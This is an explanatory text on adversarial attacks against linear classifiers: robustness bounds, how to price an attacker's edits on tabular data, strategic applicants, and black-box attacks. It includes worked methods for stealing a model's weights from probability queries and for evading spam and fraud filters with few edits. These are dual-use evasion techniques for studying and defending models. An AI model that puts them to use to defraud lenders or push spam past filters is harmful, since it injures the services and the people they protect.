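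Tanay and Griffin give a case where small changes to many pixels don't overturn the prediction. In their 100 by 100 pixel images, the left half was random noise and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class gave weights near zero to the left half and nearly equal weights to the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person couldn't name the class then either.

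Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the attack pattern in the 3-versus-7 experiment had no recognisable connection with 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin also dispute this, saying that the weights look like the average 3 minus the average 7 and that the changes are easy to see. Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of norm. The ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the weights, so it changes a pixel that hardly matters as much as one that matters a great deal, and the pattern no longer resembles a digit. The ℓ2 attack, which Tanay and Griffin used, changes each pixel in proportion to its weight.

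### A limit set by the class averages

Fawzi and colleagues proved that no method of training can make an accurate linear classifier robust if the two classes have nearly the same average input. The reasoning is short when the classes are equally common and the classifier makes no errors. Let Δ be the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. The intercept cancels, and the average margin is ½ w·Δ. Dividing by ‖w‖₂ gives the average distance to the boundary, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality satisfies

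average ℓ2 distance ≤ ½ ‖Δ‖₂.

When the classifier makes errors and has no intercept, Fawzi and colleagues add 2MR to the right-hand side, where R is the error rate and M is the maximum input length. The extra term is necessary because a model that ignores its input is perfectly robust, even though it is useless as a classifier.

Hölder's inequality extends the error-free result to other norms. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the average distance to the decision boundary is at most half the largest difference between the class averages in any single feature. So if every feature is weak evidence, meaning its average differs little between the classes, small changes to every feature will defeat any accurate linear model.

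Their example uses square images that contain one vertical line in the first class and one horizontal line in the second. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. Averaged over all positions of the line, the two classes differ only in brightness. A linear classifier can use that difference to label every image correctly, but shifting each pixel by a brings any image to the boundary. For images of 2 by 2 pixels with a = 0.05, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 0.1. A quadratic classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the direction of the line, which increases the distance to 0.71. The weakness in this example comes from a model too simple for the task and has little to do with the number of pixels.

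### Tilted boundaries

A linear model can also be much less robust than the class averages allow. Suppose the earlier model with weights (3, −2, 1) gains a fourth feature that is almost always 0, and training gives this feature a weight of 10. Predictions on natural inputs hardly ever change. But the ℓ1 norm of the weights rises from 6 to 16. Because the attacker can change the fourth feature too, the ℓ∞ distance from the input with a score of 2 to the decision boundary falls from 0.333 to 0.125.

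Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting and propose it as the main cause of strong attacks. They compare other linear classifiers with the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer average, so its weights point along Δ. If a classifier's weights lie at an angle θ to Δ, the average distance from the inputs to its boundary is ½‖Δ‖₂ cos θ, counting distances for misclassified inputs as negative. This average is largest for the nearest centroid classifier, where θ = 0, and tilting reduces it.

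Overfitting can tilt the boundary. To separate the last few hard-to-classify training examples, training can put a large weight on a direction in which the data barely vary. Tanay and Griffin showed this by replacing 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise. With regularisation, the angle was about 3 degrees. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, the angle rose to about 87 degrees, and barely visible changes could reverse a prediction. By the cosine formula, the average distance to the boundary fell to roughly a twentieth of its value with regularisation.

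Support vector machines were trained on the 3s and 7s at seven strengths of regularisation. The angle was 4 degrees at the strongest setting and 83 degrees at the weakest, which implies an eightfold difference in average distance. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, so weakening the regularisation to that point improved accuracy at some loss of robustness, but weakening it further reduced both.

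The protection depends on the scale of the features. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the data so that every direction had the same variance, a common preparatory step, the regularised classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a change with a length of around 10⁻¹⁸ could alter its predictions. Rescaling had magnified directions in which the pixels hardly varied, including some that varied only because of numerical rounding. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training neural networks against attacks removes this kind of tilt.

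### More features than training examples

When a linear regression model has more features than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the set with the smallest ℓ2 norm. In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön (2022) found that adding features to such a model can make it either more or less robust, depending on the norm used to limit the attacker's changes and the scale of the inputs.

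They first simplify the problem. The average worst-case squared error always lies between one and two times

ordinary mean squared error + ε²‖w‖*²,

so it is enough to follow the ordinary error and the dual norm of the weights as the number of features grows.

Identical features show why the two norms behave differently. If a weight of 1 on one feature is split equally among n copies of it, each copy has a weight of 1/n. The ℓ2 norm falls from 1 to 1/√n, while the ℓ1 norm stays at 1. Minimising the ℓ2 norm therefore favours spreading the weight. This weakens an ℓ2 attacker but not an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every copy by the full amount allowed.

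Ribeiro and Schön show a similar effect for features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With N training examples and n features, the ℓ2 norm falls roughly as √(N/n) as n grows, while the ℓ1 norm levels off. The ℓ1 norm can never exceed √n times the ℓ2 norm, and in their simulations it was about 0.8√n times as large. They conjecture the general form of this second result. The table uses their formula for the ℓ2 norm and the factor of 0.8, with 100 training examples, true weights with an ℓ2 norm of 1 and a noise variance of 1.

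| Number of features | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | ℓ1 norm if inputs are divided by √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.22 | 14 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 12 | 370 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 11 | 1,130 |

The falling ℓ2 norm is less impressive than it looks because, by the paper's formula for ordinary error, the model in every row predicts no better than one that always answers zero. Its weights shrink partly because 100 examples are too few to locate the signal among so many features.

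Ribeiro and Schön therefore also studied a case in which extra features are useful. They used 200 training examples, and the features were noisy measurements of 20 hidden variables that determine the outcome. Beyond 200 features, adding more kept reducing both the ordinary error and the error under an ℓ2 attack. The error under an ℓ∞ attack grew in proportion to the number of features when they scaled the inputs to keep their ℓ2 length constant, but it hardly changed when they scaled them to keep the typical size of the largest feature constant.

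The scaling matters because an input of constant length has smaller features when there are more of them, so a fixed ε becomes a larger change relative to each feature. Ribeiro and Schön point out that influential examples of linear vulnerability, including that of Goodfellow and colleagues, combine an ℓ∞ attack with inputs scaled by ℓ2 length. This gives a separate reason to support Tanay and Griffin's objection, since much of the growth with dimension disappears when the budget is scaled to the size of the features.

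Even with a consistent scale, the ℓ1 norm of a minimum-norm solution exceeds its ℓ2 norm by a factor that grows as √n. A tester who measures only ℓ2 robustness would see the model improve with every added feature and miss that ℓ∞ attacks are no less effective. Penalising the ℓ2 norm, as ridge regression does, doesn't solve this. With inputs of constant length, the ℓ1 norm kept growing under ridge regression at every penalty strength that Ribeiro and Schön tried. The Lasso, which penalises the ℓ1 norm, stopped the growth, but with enough features it shrank all the weights to zero.

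## What should the attacker's budget measure?

Scaling the inputs changed the results of Ribeiro and Schön's simulations because a budget is an assumption about which edits an attacker can afford, carry out or hide. The formulas for the best attack hold whether or not that assumption is true.

For images, a norm roughly measures how visible a change is. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) argues that this idea fails for tabular data, which mixes amounts, counts and categories. It is hard to say whether a change is noticeable when a fraudster alters a payment from $200 to $201, or sends it from an iPhone instead of an Android phone. Noticeability may not matter either, because a fraudster who can get $2,000 past the detector has no reason to keep the payment close to $200. Kireev and colleagues would instead measure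 what an edit costs the attacker, as early research on spam did.

### Units and scaling

Dividing a feature by a constant and multiplying its weight by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes what a budget permits. Suppose the first feature of the earlier model, with weights (3, −2, 1), is a length in metres. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change the length by ten centimetres, and the score can fall by up to 0.6. If the length is in centimetres instead, its weight becomes 0.03 and the same budget permits a change of only one millimetre. The largest possible fall is then 0.1 × (0.03 + 2 + 1) = 0.303, so the change of unit alone makes the model look about twice as robust.

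A common remedy is to standardise the features, which means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A budget of 0.1 then permits a change of a tenth of a standard deviation in every feature. The budget no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of units, but it now assumes that features which vary more between people are easier to falsify. If applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000 and their ages one of 12 years, an applicant can misstate income by up to $4,000 and age by up to 1.2 years. In practice, an applicant may be able to overstate income by far more than $4,000 but may not be able to change a date of birth that the lender checks.

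The assumption is especially doubtful for yes/no features. If a fraction p of messages contain a word, the feature recording whether the word is present has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Adding the word changes the feature by 2 standard deviations when half of all messages contain it and by about 10 when only 1% do. A spammer can type a rare word as easily as a common one, so standardising makes rare words look much harder to add than they are.

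Another option is to rescale each feature so that its smallest value in the data becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. The budget then depends on the most extreme records. If one applicant earns $5 million, a budget of 0.1 lets everyone misstate their income by about $500,000.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) scaled features this way and attacked logistic regression and three neural networks on 11 datasets, with budgets from 0.01 to 1. Logistic regression was the most vulnerable model on the datasets with only numerical features, and it often failed suddenly at a particular budget. Sudden failure would be expected if many inputs have similar margins, since the same threshold, ε‖w‖₁, applies to all of them.

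They then chose 0.3 as a standard budget for ℓ∞ attacks and checked whether the altered records still resembled the data, using a distance that allows for correlations between features. Nearly all the census records altered by the fast gradient sign method counted as outliers, as did all the altered records about criminal defendants. These rates need to be compared with the rate among unaltered records, some of which probably count as outliers too, because an attack that hardly moved the census records still produced outlier rates of 14% to 34%. Even so, a budget that seems moderate after scaling can produce records unlike any that a real person would submit.

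### Prices for edits

Lowd and Meek's cost function, Σ aᵢ|δᵢ|, gives each feature its own price aᵢ per unit of change. Spending one unit on feature i moves the score by |wᵢ|/aᵢ. If the features can take any value, the attacker should spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest ratio, because any other feature gives the same fall in score at a higher price. The cheapest way to reach the boundary therefore costs

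|score| / (largest |wᵢ|/aᵢ).

In the three-feature example, the score is 2. The table shows how much budget the attacker needs to reach the boundary by changing one feature, first when a unit change in any feature uses 1 unit of budget, and then when it uses 6, 1 and 1 units for the three features respectively.

| Feature | Weight | Change needed | Cost at equal prices | Cost at prices 6, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
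| 1 | 3 | −0.667 | **0.667** | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | +1 | 1 | **1** |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

When changes to every feature use up the budget at the same rate, the attacker changes feature 1, which has the largest weight. When changes to feature 1 use it up six times as fast, the attacker changes feature 2 instead. A defender who looked only at the weights would then guard the wrong feature.

Assigning a cost to each feature is equivalent to rescaling the features. Multiplying each feature by its cost per unit of change turns Lowd and Meek's cost function into an ordinary ℓ1 norm. Conversely, standardising the features and then using an ℓ1 budget implicitly sets each feature's cost per original unit to one over its standard deviation.

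Kireev and colleagues also allow the price to depend on the direction of the change. For example, an applicant can understate their debts by leaving out a loan, but has little reason to invent one. This doesn't complicate the attack on a linear model, because only one direction of change in each feature lowers the score, and the attacker needs only the price for that direction.

A linear measure counts the tenth unit of change as much as the first. If large lies are disproportionately risky, the budget might use the square of each change instead, as Σ aᵢδᵢ². The attacker then spreads the change over several features in proportion to wᵢ/aᵢ. With the same values of 6, 1 and 1 for aᵢ, the smallest change by this measure that brings the score to zero is (−0.154, +0.615, −0.308).

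Some researchers limit how much each feature can change but set no overall budget. Kireev and colleagues object that this ignores the total cost of an attack, because changing one feature leaves the attacker just as free to change all the others. Separate limits are still sensible when each feature is checked separately. If a lender accepts any stated income within 10% of a payslip and any stated rent within 10% of a lease, an applicant who misstates the income can still misstate the rent by up to 10%.

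### Yes/no features

A yes/no feature can only flip. Turning it on changes the score by wᵢ, and turning it off changes it by −wᵢ. When every flip counts equally toward the budget, the attacker starts with the flip that lowers the score most, as in the earlier spam example, and continues until the score reaches the boundary.

When flips have different costs, choosing them in order of score reduction per unit of cost can waste budget, because the attacker can't make part of a flip. Suppose the score must fall by 1.0. Flip A lowers it by 0.9 and costs 1, and flip B lowers it by 1.0 and costs 1.2. Flip A has the better ratio, 0.90 against 0.83, so the attacker makes it first. The score is still 0.1 too high, so the attacker must also make flip B, for a total cost of 2.2. Flip B alone would have been enough, at a cost of 1.2.

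This is the knapsack problem mentioned earlier. Dalvi and colleagues solve it one feature at a time. Let C(i, g) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least g using only the first i edits. The attacker either skips edit i or makes it, so

C(i, g) = the smaller of C(i − 1, g) and costᵢ + C(i − 1, g − gainᵢ).

The cost is zero when no more reduction is needed, and infinite when the score is still too high but no edits remain. In the example, edit A alone can't lower the score by 1.0, so C(1, 1.0) is infinite. Making edit B leaves nothing to reduce, so C(2, 1.0) = 1.2 + 0 = 1.2. The procedure stores each answer in a table. If the gains are rounded to whole steps, the running time is at most the number of steps to the boundary times the total number of values the features can take.

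A tester who needs only a guaranteed lower bound can skip the table. If the attacker could make fractions of edits, the best plan would be all of A and a tenth of B, for a total of 1.12. No real attack can have a lower total, so the true minimum lies between 1.12 and the 2.2 from the ratio rule. Dalvi and colleagues use a simpler bound of this kind to discard messages that are too far from the boundary to be worth disguising.

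Choosing edits by their ratio usually works well. Kireev and colleagues compared a quick search of this type with an exact one across several models. The quick search's median attack cost no more than the cheapest possible one, and the average was 1.8 times as expensive, but a few cost over 100 times as much. A tester who relies on the quick search could therefore badly overestimate how robust particular records are.

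Categories need an extra rule. A model usually represents a category, such as type of employment, by a group of yes/no columns, exactly one of which equals 1. Changing the category turns one column off and another on, so the score changes by the difference between their weights. An ordinary ℓ∞ attack ignores the rule and moves each column by a fraction, so the altered input no longer matches any single type of employment. In He and colleagues' tests of logistic regression on data with categories, such attacks altered 40% to 52% of these columns.

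Storing categories as code numbers can make the problem worse. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack on network records pushed the code for a connection's state as high as 247,739, which corresponds to no state. A version of the attack with rules for valid values avoided this and took little extra time.

### Features that cannot move freely

If the attacker can't change a feature, the tester should leave its weight out of the dual norm. If feature 1 in the example is fixed, the ℓ1 norm of the remaining weights is 3 instead of 6, and the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary doubles from 0.333 to 0.667. If a feature can only be increased, its weight should be included only if increasing the feature lowers the score. If all three features can only be increased, only feature 2 helps the attacker, and the ℓ∞ distance rises to 1.

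Removing every feature that attackers can change makes evasion impossible, but how much accuracy falls varies greatly. Kireev and colleagues blanked out these features in three datasets and averaged the results over their models. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 77.3% at detecting Twitter bots, from 75.5% to 68.5% at detecting payment fraud, and from 68.0% to 55.6% at predicting home-loan defaults. For the bot detector, removing the features is clearly better than keeping them.

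Features may also be linked. Suppose that raising feature 2 by one unit always raises feature 1 by 0.5. Each unit added to feature 2 then changes the score by −2 + 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the attacker must raise feature 2 by 4 units, rather than 1, to reach the boundary. If feature 1 rose by a full unit instead, raising feature 2 would increase the score, and the attacker would have to lower feature 2.

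A general method is to describe the attack by the attacker's actions, such as borrowing $1,000 less, rather than by the features. An action's weight is the sum, over all features, of the feature's weight times how much the action changes that feature. If the features change linearly with the actions, every earlier formula applies, with actions in place of features and a budget on the actions. Rules such as "open accounts can't exceed total accounts" turn the search for the smallest attack into a linear program, which computers can still solve exactly. Nonlinear relationships are harder to handle. For example, a loan's monthly instalment is proportional to the amount borrowed if the interest rate and term are fixed, but it is not a linear function of the term.

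When the rules are complicated, attackers can search by trial and error. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes an attack on credit scoring that uses a genetic algorithm to balance four aims, including keeping the change small and obeying the domain's rules. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses another attack, CaFA, on tabular data. CaFA learns from the data which combinations of values are forbidden. It first attacks without enforcing these rules, then repairs any record that breaks them.

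The tester should apply the rules during the attack, because filtering out invalid records afterwards can make a model look much safer than it is. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on loans from Lending Club, an online lending company, using the same neural network and a budget of 0.1 after scaling. Filtering left an average of 3.7 valid records that fooled the network, compared with 2,832.3 for an attack that changed only what a borrower controls and kept the instalment consistent with the loan terms at every step. FraudBench includes logistic regression only as part of an ensemble, but the reason for the gap also applies to linear models. The best unrestricted attack changes every feature that helps, so it nearly always breaks a rule, even when a valid attack exists nearby.

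Zeng and colleagues also found that a record can satisfy every database rule even though no fraudster could produce it. On online card payments, enforcing valid values during the attack increased the number of successful attacks that produced valid records, but restricting the attack to features that a fraudster controls reduced that number again.

### From a list of numbers to a real object

So far the attacker has edited the features directly. But a malware writer has to edit a program, and the detector then extracts features from it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) separates the feature space, where the model works, from the problem space of real objects. Usually no formula turns a desired list of features back into a working program.

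They list four things that anyone designing a real attack should specify:

- which edits the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it;
- what the object must still do, which for malware means the harmful behaviour;
- whether the result would look genuine to a person who inspected it; and
- which automatic clean-up steps the edit must survive, such as the removal of code that never runs.

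Real edits also have side effects. To add one feature to a program, an attacker may have to add other code that the feature depends on, and that code adds features too. If the intended change is δ and the side effects are η, a linear model's score changes by w·δ + w·η. Suppose the attacker in the three-feature example raises feature 2 by 1, which should bring the score to zero, but the edit also raises feature 3 by 0.4. The score is then 0.4 and the attack fails. Side effects can also help the attacker, and they may differ between programs, so the attacker often has to make the edit to find out how it changes the score.

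Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some successful change to the features obeys the feature-level constraints. The exact calculations for linear models are therefore useful to a defender even when the attacker edits programs. If no permitted change to the features reaches the boundary, no edited program can reach it either, provided that the constraints allow everything an attacker could really do. But a successful change to the features guarantees a real attack only if the attacker knows how to produce every permitted change.

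They also argue that a cap on the total change to the features is less relevant for real objects. An attacker who copies a block of code from a harmless app into a malicious one has to do the work of copying it, but may not care whether the block switches on three features or thirty.

### Budgets in money

Kireev and colleagues tested their cost-based budgets on logistic regression, boosted decision trees and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. For payment fraud, they used prices in illegal online markets as the basis for assuming that changing the device type costs $0.10, changing the email domain $0.20, and obtaining another type of payment card $20. Averaged over the three models, the attack succeeded 45% of the time with a budget of $10 and 57% with $30. The difference is easy to interpret because only the larger budget is enough for a new card.

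A fixed budget sets the same spending limit for every attack, however much success is worth. Kireev and colleagues therefore also study an attacker who requires a profit. If success is worth g and the attacker wants to gain at least τ, they will spend at most g − τ, so they would be willing to spend more on a $2,000 fraud than on a $200 one. For a linear model, the tester can still count vulnerable inputs exactly by comparing the cheapest attack on each input with that input's budget.

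The choice of budget made a large difference for the Twitter bots, where Kireev and colleagues took an account's value to be its number of followers. Attackers succeeded 80% of the time when they would spend up to 1,000 on any account, but 22% of the time when they would never spend more than the account was worth. The fixed budget gave a higher figure because it included attacks that would have lost money.

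We can learn little about logistic regression from these results. On the payment data, attacks succeeded at least 50 percentage points less often against it than against TabNet, but its accuracy was only 62%, and a model that has learned little from the features gives an attacker little to exploit. On the home-loan data it did no better than a random baseline, so Kireev and colleagues left it out. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) also includes logistic regression, alongside two neural networks. It allows changes only to features that loan applicants can alter, but doesn't measure the cost of those changes in money.

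### Applicants who respond to the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) treats editing as a game with two moves. A lender first chooses a rule. Each applicant then changes their features if approval is worth more to them than the changes cost. Kireev and colleagues point out that researchers in this field don't regard the applicants as adversaries, and that they usually give every approval the same value.

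Suppose the lender uses the three-feature model and approves anyone with a positive score. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant, and the prices are again 6, 1 and 1. Spending 1 on feature 2 raises the score by 2, so every applicant whose score before editing is above −2 can profitably get approved. A lender who expects this can require a score above 2 instead. This approves the same people as the original rule would if nobody edited their features.

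The correction hurts applicants who deserve approval. Somebody with an honest score of 0.5 must now spend 0.75 on edits to get a loan that the original rule would have given them without any edits. The correction also depends on everyone facing the same prices. If some applicants can make the edits at half price, they can raise their scores by 4, and those with honest scores between −2 and 0 still get approved.

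Robust error is too pessimistic here, as it is for a spam filter, because every applicant in the game wants approval.

Some edits change the outcome as well as the prediction, as when an applicant finds a better-paid job. For linear regression, suppose that actually changing the features by δ changes the true outcome by β·δ, where β lists the causal effect of each feature. The prediction changes by w·δ, so the edit changes the error by (w − β)·δ. All the earlier results for regression hold with w − β in place of w. The fixed-label analysis is correct if β is zero, because edits then change only the prediction. If β equals w, the error stays the same however much the applicant changes.

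For w = (3, −2, 1) and β = (3, 0, 0), only changes to the second and third features can mislead the model. The dual norm for an ℓ∞ attack falls from ‖w‖₁ = 6 to ‖w − β‖₁ = 3. Treating the label as fixed would double the apparent vulnerability by counting real improvements as attacks. But β can't be inferred from the trained weights alone, because they describe how the features and the outcome vary together, which may differ from how the features affect the outcome. Estimating β requires causal evidence, such as an experiment.

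Kireev and colleagues, by contrast, don't require the true class to stay the same. They argue that any feasible edit is a threat if it achieves the attacker's goal within budget. This is reasonable for payment fraud, since switching phones doesn't make a stolen card legitimate. It is less convincing for their home-loan data, where applicants can raise their income at a price of $1 for each extra dollar. A real rise in income may also make repayment more likely.

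### Choosing and reporting a budget

A single value of ε doesn't show most of these choices. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses an attack budget of 0.5 for every dataset, so the same number represents different real edits in each. A security evaluation curve is more informative, and the tester can draw it from the smallest budget needed for a successful attack on each input.

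The table applies this to the ten test margins from the earlier example. The columns use the same model and inputs and differ only in their assumptions about the attacker.

| Total budget | All prices 1 | Prices 6, 1, 1 | Prices 6, 1, 1, with feature 2 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 60% |

At a budget of 1, the robust error is 80%, 60% or 30%, depending on what the attacker can do. A fraud investigator might be able to judge which figure applies if the budget is in dollars, hours of work or words added, but nobody can tell from the model alone. If the tester has standardised the features, stating the budget this way means converting ε back to the original units and reporting how much it allows each feature to change, such as $4,000 for income.

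A random-noise test can help show when a budget is too large to be informative. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares attacks on network-traffic classifiers with random changes of the same size. At the larger budgets, random changes fooled one model, TabICL, almost as often as the attack did. A high error rate at such a budget shows that the model is sensitive to changes in general, but is little evidence of the attacker's skill. The tests also let the attacker change every feature in standardised units. As the paper acknowledges, a successful change may therefore not correspond to any traffic a real network could carry.

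Reported changes are also worth checking against the stated budget. With five features, a change within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.3 × √5 ≈ 0.67. On a dataset with five features, He and colleagues report an average ℓ2 length of 1.27 for projected gradient descent, a repeated version of the sign method, against logistic regression. That attack must have exceeded the standard budget of 0.3, so its results aren't comparable with those of attacks that stayed within it.

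Defenders rarely know an attacker's costs exactly, but Kireev and colleagues note that a lower bound is enough for a guarantee, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. If every estimated cost is within a factor of two of the true one, so is the estimated cost of the cheapest attack, and the tester can draw one curve for the low costs and another for the high ones.

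## What can an attacker do without seeing the weights?

A spammer who targets a webmail provider can't read the filter's weights, but can open an account there, send it messages and see which ones reach the inbox. An attacker can work out a model's weights from a few queries if it returns exact probabilities, but needs many more if it returns only a class. An attacker who can't query the model has to estimate its weights from similar data.

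### When the model returns a probability

Anyone who sees a logistic regression model's probability p can undo the sigmoid function and recover the score:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b.

Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and intercept. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, provided none of the equations is redundant.

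Suppose the model is the earlier one, with weights (3, −2, 1) and intercept −1, and the attacker sends it four inputs.

| Input | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.8808 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.0474 | −3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5000 | 0 |

The first row gives the intercept, −1. Subtracting it from the other three gives the weights 3, −2 and 1. The attacker can now compute any white-box attack without sending another query.

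Linear regression is even easier to copy because its prediction is already the score. Lowd and Meek asked when an outsider could work out a pricing function, such as one that sets car insurance rates. If the function is linear, an outsider who knows its d features can work it out from d + 1 quotes.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression models trained on six two-class datasets (*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, 2016). It needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy agreed with the original on all the inputs they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than a billionth on average. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so the size of the training set doesn't matter. At Google's prices at the time, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. The attacker can also choose all the inputs in advance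 and send them in one batch, which leaves the provider little chance to notice a pattern and intervene.

They also copied models they had trained on Amazon's machine learning service. One copy took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds.

For models with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues solved the equations by numerical optimisation, using up to 650 queries. In a softmax model, the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their scores, which is linear in the features. If the probabilities are exact, d + 1 queries therefore determine every difference between the classes' weights, and the predictions depend only on these differences. The largest model had 64 features and ten classes, so 65 queries would be enough.

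Rounding the probabilities is an obvious defence, but it barely weakens the attack in this example. With two decimal places, the four answers become 0.27, 0.88, 0.05 and 0.50, and the attacker estimates the weights as (2.99, −1.95, 0.99). An ℓ∞ attacker loses nothing, because the best ℓ∞ change depends only on the signs of the weights, which the estimates have right. An ℓ2 attacker who moves the input against the estimated weights still gets over 99.99% of the largest possible fall in score.

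Rounding to one decimal place hinders the attack more, because the third answer becomes 0.0, which has no finite log-odds. But the attacker can vary one feature until the answer switches from 0.5 to 0.6, where the probability is 0.55 and the score is therefore 0.20. They can locate this switch as precisely as they like by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. With rounding, the attacker needs more queries but can still recover the weights.

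### When the model returns only a class

If a provider returns only the predicted class, the attacker can't learn the overall scale of the weights. The attacker doesn't need it, because the scale affects neither the predicted class nor an input's distance to the boundary.

Lowd and Meek defined the attacker's aim as finding an input that the classifier accepts as harmless at close to the lowest possible cost. An input's cost measures how far it is from the input the attacker would ideally send, and the lowest cost of any accepted input is called the minimal adversarial cost. An attack succeeds if it gets close to this minimum using a number of queries that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker starts with one flagged input and one accepted input, and knows the features and the cost of changing each one.

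Their method for features that can take any value finds the ratios between the weights. Suppose the three-feature model flags any input with a positive score. The attacker knows that it flags (1, 0.5, 1) and accepts (0, 1, 0).

1. The attacker changes the flagged input into the accepted one, one feature at a time. After the first change, to (0, 0.5, 1), the model accepts the input, so the first feature has a positive weight.
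2. By trying values of the first feature between 0 and 1, and halving the interval each time, the attacker finds the boundary at 0.333. Ten queries narrow the interval about a thousandfold.
3. The attacker lowers the first feature by one more unit, to −0.667. The input is now inside the accepted region, and its distance from the boundary serves as a unit of measurement.
4. From there, the attacker finds how far each of the other features must move to bring the input back to the boundary. The second must fall by 1.5 and the third must rise by 3.

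A feature that has to move three times as far has a third of the weight, so the weights are in the ratio 3 to −2 to 1. The attacker picks the feature with the largest weight relative to how hard it is to change, then searches along that feature from the ideal input. If all the features are equally hard to change, the attacker lowers the first feature by 0.667, as in the white-box case.

The last step would never end for a feature with a weight of zero. Lowd and Meek avoid this by giving up on a feature once the distance shows that its weight is too small, given the penalty for changing each feature, for it to be the best one to change. They prove that the method can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum total penalty with polynomially many queries.

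This search doesn't work on yes/no features because they have no values between 0 and 1. Such a feature can affect the class only if some combination of the other features brings the score close enough to the boundary that flipping this one changes the class. Even deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

An attacker who doesn't know all the weights can still find a small change that gets spam past the filter. When every edit counts equally, Lowd and Meek's attack starts from a legitimate message and treats each difference from the spam message as an edit. It then undoes single edits, or replaces two edits with one, wherever the filter still accepts the result.

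For the earlier spam filter, suppose the spam contains "pills" and "offer" and the legitimate message contains "meeting" and "regards", so the messages differ by four words. The spammer starts with the legitimate message and puts back "offer" and then "pills". The message now has all four words, scores −0.5 and still gets through. The filter blocks it if the spammer removes either "meeting" or "regards", so two edits to the original spam remain, adding "meeting" and adding "regards". But the spammer can replace both with a single edit, deleting "pills" from the original spam, which gives a score of −0.2 and is the fewest edits possible.

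The search finds a solution that uses at most twice the minimum number of edits. If another solution used fewer than half as many, its most useful edit would lower the score by more than the two least useful edits in the search's solution combined, and the search would already have replaced those two with it.

Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of this search on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 yes/no features. The simulated spammer didn't know the full list of features and chose words from a dictionary or a shorter list. Each row of the table covers 1,000 attempts, excluding those that failed at the start.

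| Filter | Words available | Median edits | Median edits relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Logistic regression | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

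No attempt in the table used more than 1.5 times the minimum number of edits. The shorter list cut the queries against logistic regression by more than 90% but required two extra edits. Logistic regression took fewer edits to evade than naive Bayes because it had more large weights. The spammer could not begin the attack in 16.3% of the attempts against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against logistic regression, because changing words in the body of the message never changed the class. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually get around this by editing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages.

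Ten thousand test messages is a lot for one advertisement, but spammers who know which words are typical of legitimate mail can use the good-word attack, which takes far fewer.

### Searching without recovering the weights

An attacker needs only one small edit that evades the classifier, and can find it without learning most of what the weights would reveal. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, search for this edit directly. When an edit's size is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, they guess the size of the smallest edit that works, then test every edit of that size that changes a single feature. If the classifier accepts any of the resulting inputs, the smallest edit is no larger than the guess. If it flags them all, the smallest edit is larger, because any edit of the guessed size that changes several features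 produces a weighted average of those inputs. A linear classifier that flags a set of inputs also flags their weighted averages.

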